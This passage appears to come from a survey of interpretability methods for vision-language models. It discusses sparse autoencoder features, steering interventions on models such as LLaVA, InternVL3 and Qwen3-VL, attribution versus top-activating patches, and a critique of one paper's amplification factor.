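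Researchers have recently run tests of the second kind on vision-language models. Most of these tests use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction is a feature and ideally stands for one concept, whereas a single unit of the original layer often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, inserted a sparse autoencoder after the image encoder of LLaVA. They set one feature to a chosen value for every image token, converted the result back into ordinary activation vectors, and had LLaVA generate text from them. When LLaVA was given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising the "pencil" feature made it write first about pencil-like qualities and finally only about pencils.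 When it was given a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering the "knife" feature made it call the knives wooden utensils and then leave them out, while it still mentioned the strawberries and the board.

They also tested 1,000 features on the white image and asked for a one-word description. The CLIP similarity between that word and the images that normally activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283, so the increase was about half the difference between random and correct pairs.

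This is good evidence that the features can affect the output in the way their names suggest. It is weaker evidence that LLaVA relies on them for ordinary pictures, because the researchers set them to extreme values. An absent feature has a value of zero, so setting it to a negative value does more than remove it.

Intervening on a feature can also correct the name given to it. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) added a feature's direction to the activation vectors of a white image and asked the model to describe the image. They compared the result with a description based on the five images that activated the feature most, a method much like the global part of MultiViz's third stage. For one feature, the five images suggested a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, but the intervention produced a description of a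 dense tangle of thin branches with dark berries. Birds often sit on branches, so the images alone couldn't show which of the two the feature represented.

Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in where they located the feature in images. In the model InternVL3, descriptions based on the top images with heatmaps named an animal for 125 of these features, where descriptions based on the intervention had given background. The rate across all features is presumably much lower, since the researchers chose these 300 for their disagreement.

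Overall, however, top images led to better descriptions than the intervention did. To test each description, the researchers had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how often these activated the feature more than random photographs did. For InternVL3, the rate was 66% for descriptions from the intervention, 78% for those from top images with heatmaps, and 83% when the model received both the images and the intervention. Random directions gave clearly worse descriptions than real features.

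Even the patch where a feature is most active can mislead readers about what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature, labelled "despair", that was most active at a patch of bare floor. Attribution traced it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and it responded only when a frowning face was also present. The researchers judged by eye that, by layer 22, about 14 of the first 100 features had this kind of mismatch. When they added patches one by one to a blank image, the patches chosen by attribution restored a feature's activity faster than the patches where it had been most active. This supports MultiViz's use of attribution for hidden units, although a mostly blank image is as unusual an input as MultiSHAP's masked ones.

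*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with positions. The model had to name the color of a square to one side of a reference object. Using probes, the researchers found that the image tokens contained information about the order of the objects. But exchanging only the tokens at the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer they tried. When they also exchanged the strips of background around the squares, the model named the other color. A heatmap that marked only the squares would have left out part of what determined the answer.

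Removing features gives more direct evidence that a model relies on them than adding them does. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, selected features in a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B that were more active for particular types of reasoning questions. Setting less than 0.5% of the layer's 32,768 features to zero changed 57% of the model's answers. Doubling a set of these features changed 11.4% of answers on test questions but raised accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points, or about two questions in 600. Evidently, an answer can depend on a feature without improving when that feature is strengthened.

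Zhou also combined this set with a second one, which distinguishes reasoning from plain captioning, and accuracy fell by 1.71 points. Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere when amplified together. But the paper's formula multiplies each selected feature by a factor $\lambda$, and Zhou used $\lambda = 2$ for the single set and $\lambda = 0.5$ for the combination, to make the total changes equally large. If the program followed the formula, it halved the combined features, and one would expect accuracy to fall when features the model needs are weakened. A factor of 1.5 would have tested the claim, because it strengthens the features by as much as a factor of 0.5 weakens them.
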